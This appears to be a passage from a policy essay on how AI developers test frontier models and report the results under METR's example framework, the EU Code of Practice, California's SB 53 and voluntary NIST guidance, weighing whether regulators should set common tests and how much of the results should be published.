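The November version also commits the developer to running at least light tests after each phase of further training and before giving the model new tools. A company that did so would have some evidence about a late snapshot like the released o1. But the Code exempts these light tests from its standards for full evaluations, and METR's framework doesn't require the developer to publish each result. METR warns that its example may not fully comply with either set of rules, and it doesn't claim that following the example is enough to make the risks acceptable.

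### Guidance without legal force

Public bodies also advise developers on testing, but their advice is not binding by itself. In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, published voluntary draft practices for running automated benchmarks and reporting the results. The chairs of the EU drafting groups note that the UK's AISI has no regulation to enforce.

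Guidance can gain legal force indirectly. California requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", and then to comply with that framework. A developer that commits in its framework to NIST's reporting practices must therefore follow them, but it could instead explain that it uses its own methods.

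The EU Code gives a smaller role to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies. When signatories list possible risks, they must take account of relevant information from the network that the AI Office has endorsed for that purpose. This could affect which risks a developer tests for, but it doesn't give developers a common format for the results.

### Whether the law should require common tests

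In SB 53, California's legislators declared that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The rest of the law makes reporting mandatory but doesn't standardise the tests. A shared test would reduce each developer's freedom to choose the questions and setup that suit its model. Kaiyom and colleagues found that developers rarely supply comparable results unprompted. Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark suggests that rival companies can use a shared test without revealing trade secrets.

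The main argument against common tests is that they go out of date. The chairs of the EU drafting groups suggested reviewing the Code about every two years, but Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months. A test written into the Code could stop being useful long before the next review, and developers would still have to report its results.

This is a strong argument against naming a test in a statute, but a weaker one against letting an agency choose the test. An agency could keep the questions private, replace them each year and run the test itself on every model, with the safeguards on and off. The Code instead requires "state-of-the-art" methods, a standard that can change as research advances but lets each developer pick its own test. For dangerous subjects such as biology, an agency would need scarce experts and secure facilities, so it would probably have to start with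 a few risks.

A second objection is that the most useful details should go to regulators rather than the public. An AI Office specialist can learn a lot from five randomly selected answers to questions about weapons, but no developer should publish those answers. Regulators can also demand more samples and question the engineers, while most readers would struggle to understand the full record. Confidential reports may therefore lead to better decisions about whether a model is safe to sell.

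Customers and independent researchers also make decisions, but they can't use a report they never see. The reasons for keeping reports secret don't apply to a short label stating which version and safeguards were tested. Signatories to the EU Code already have to give the AI Office most of that information, so printing it beside each published figure would take them very little extra work.
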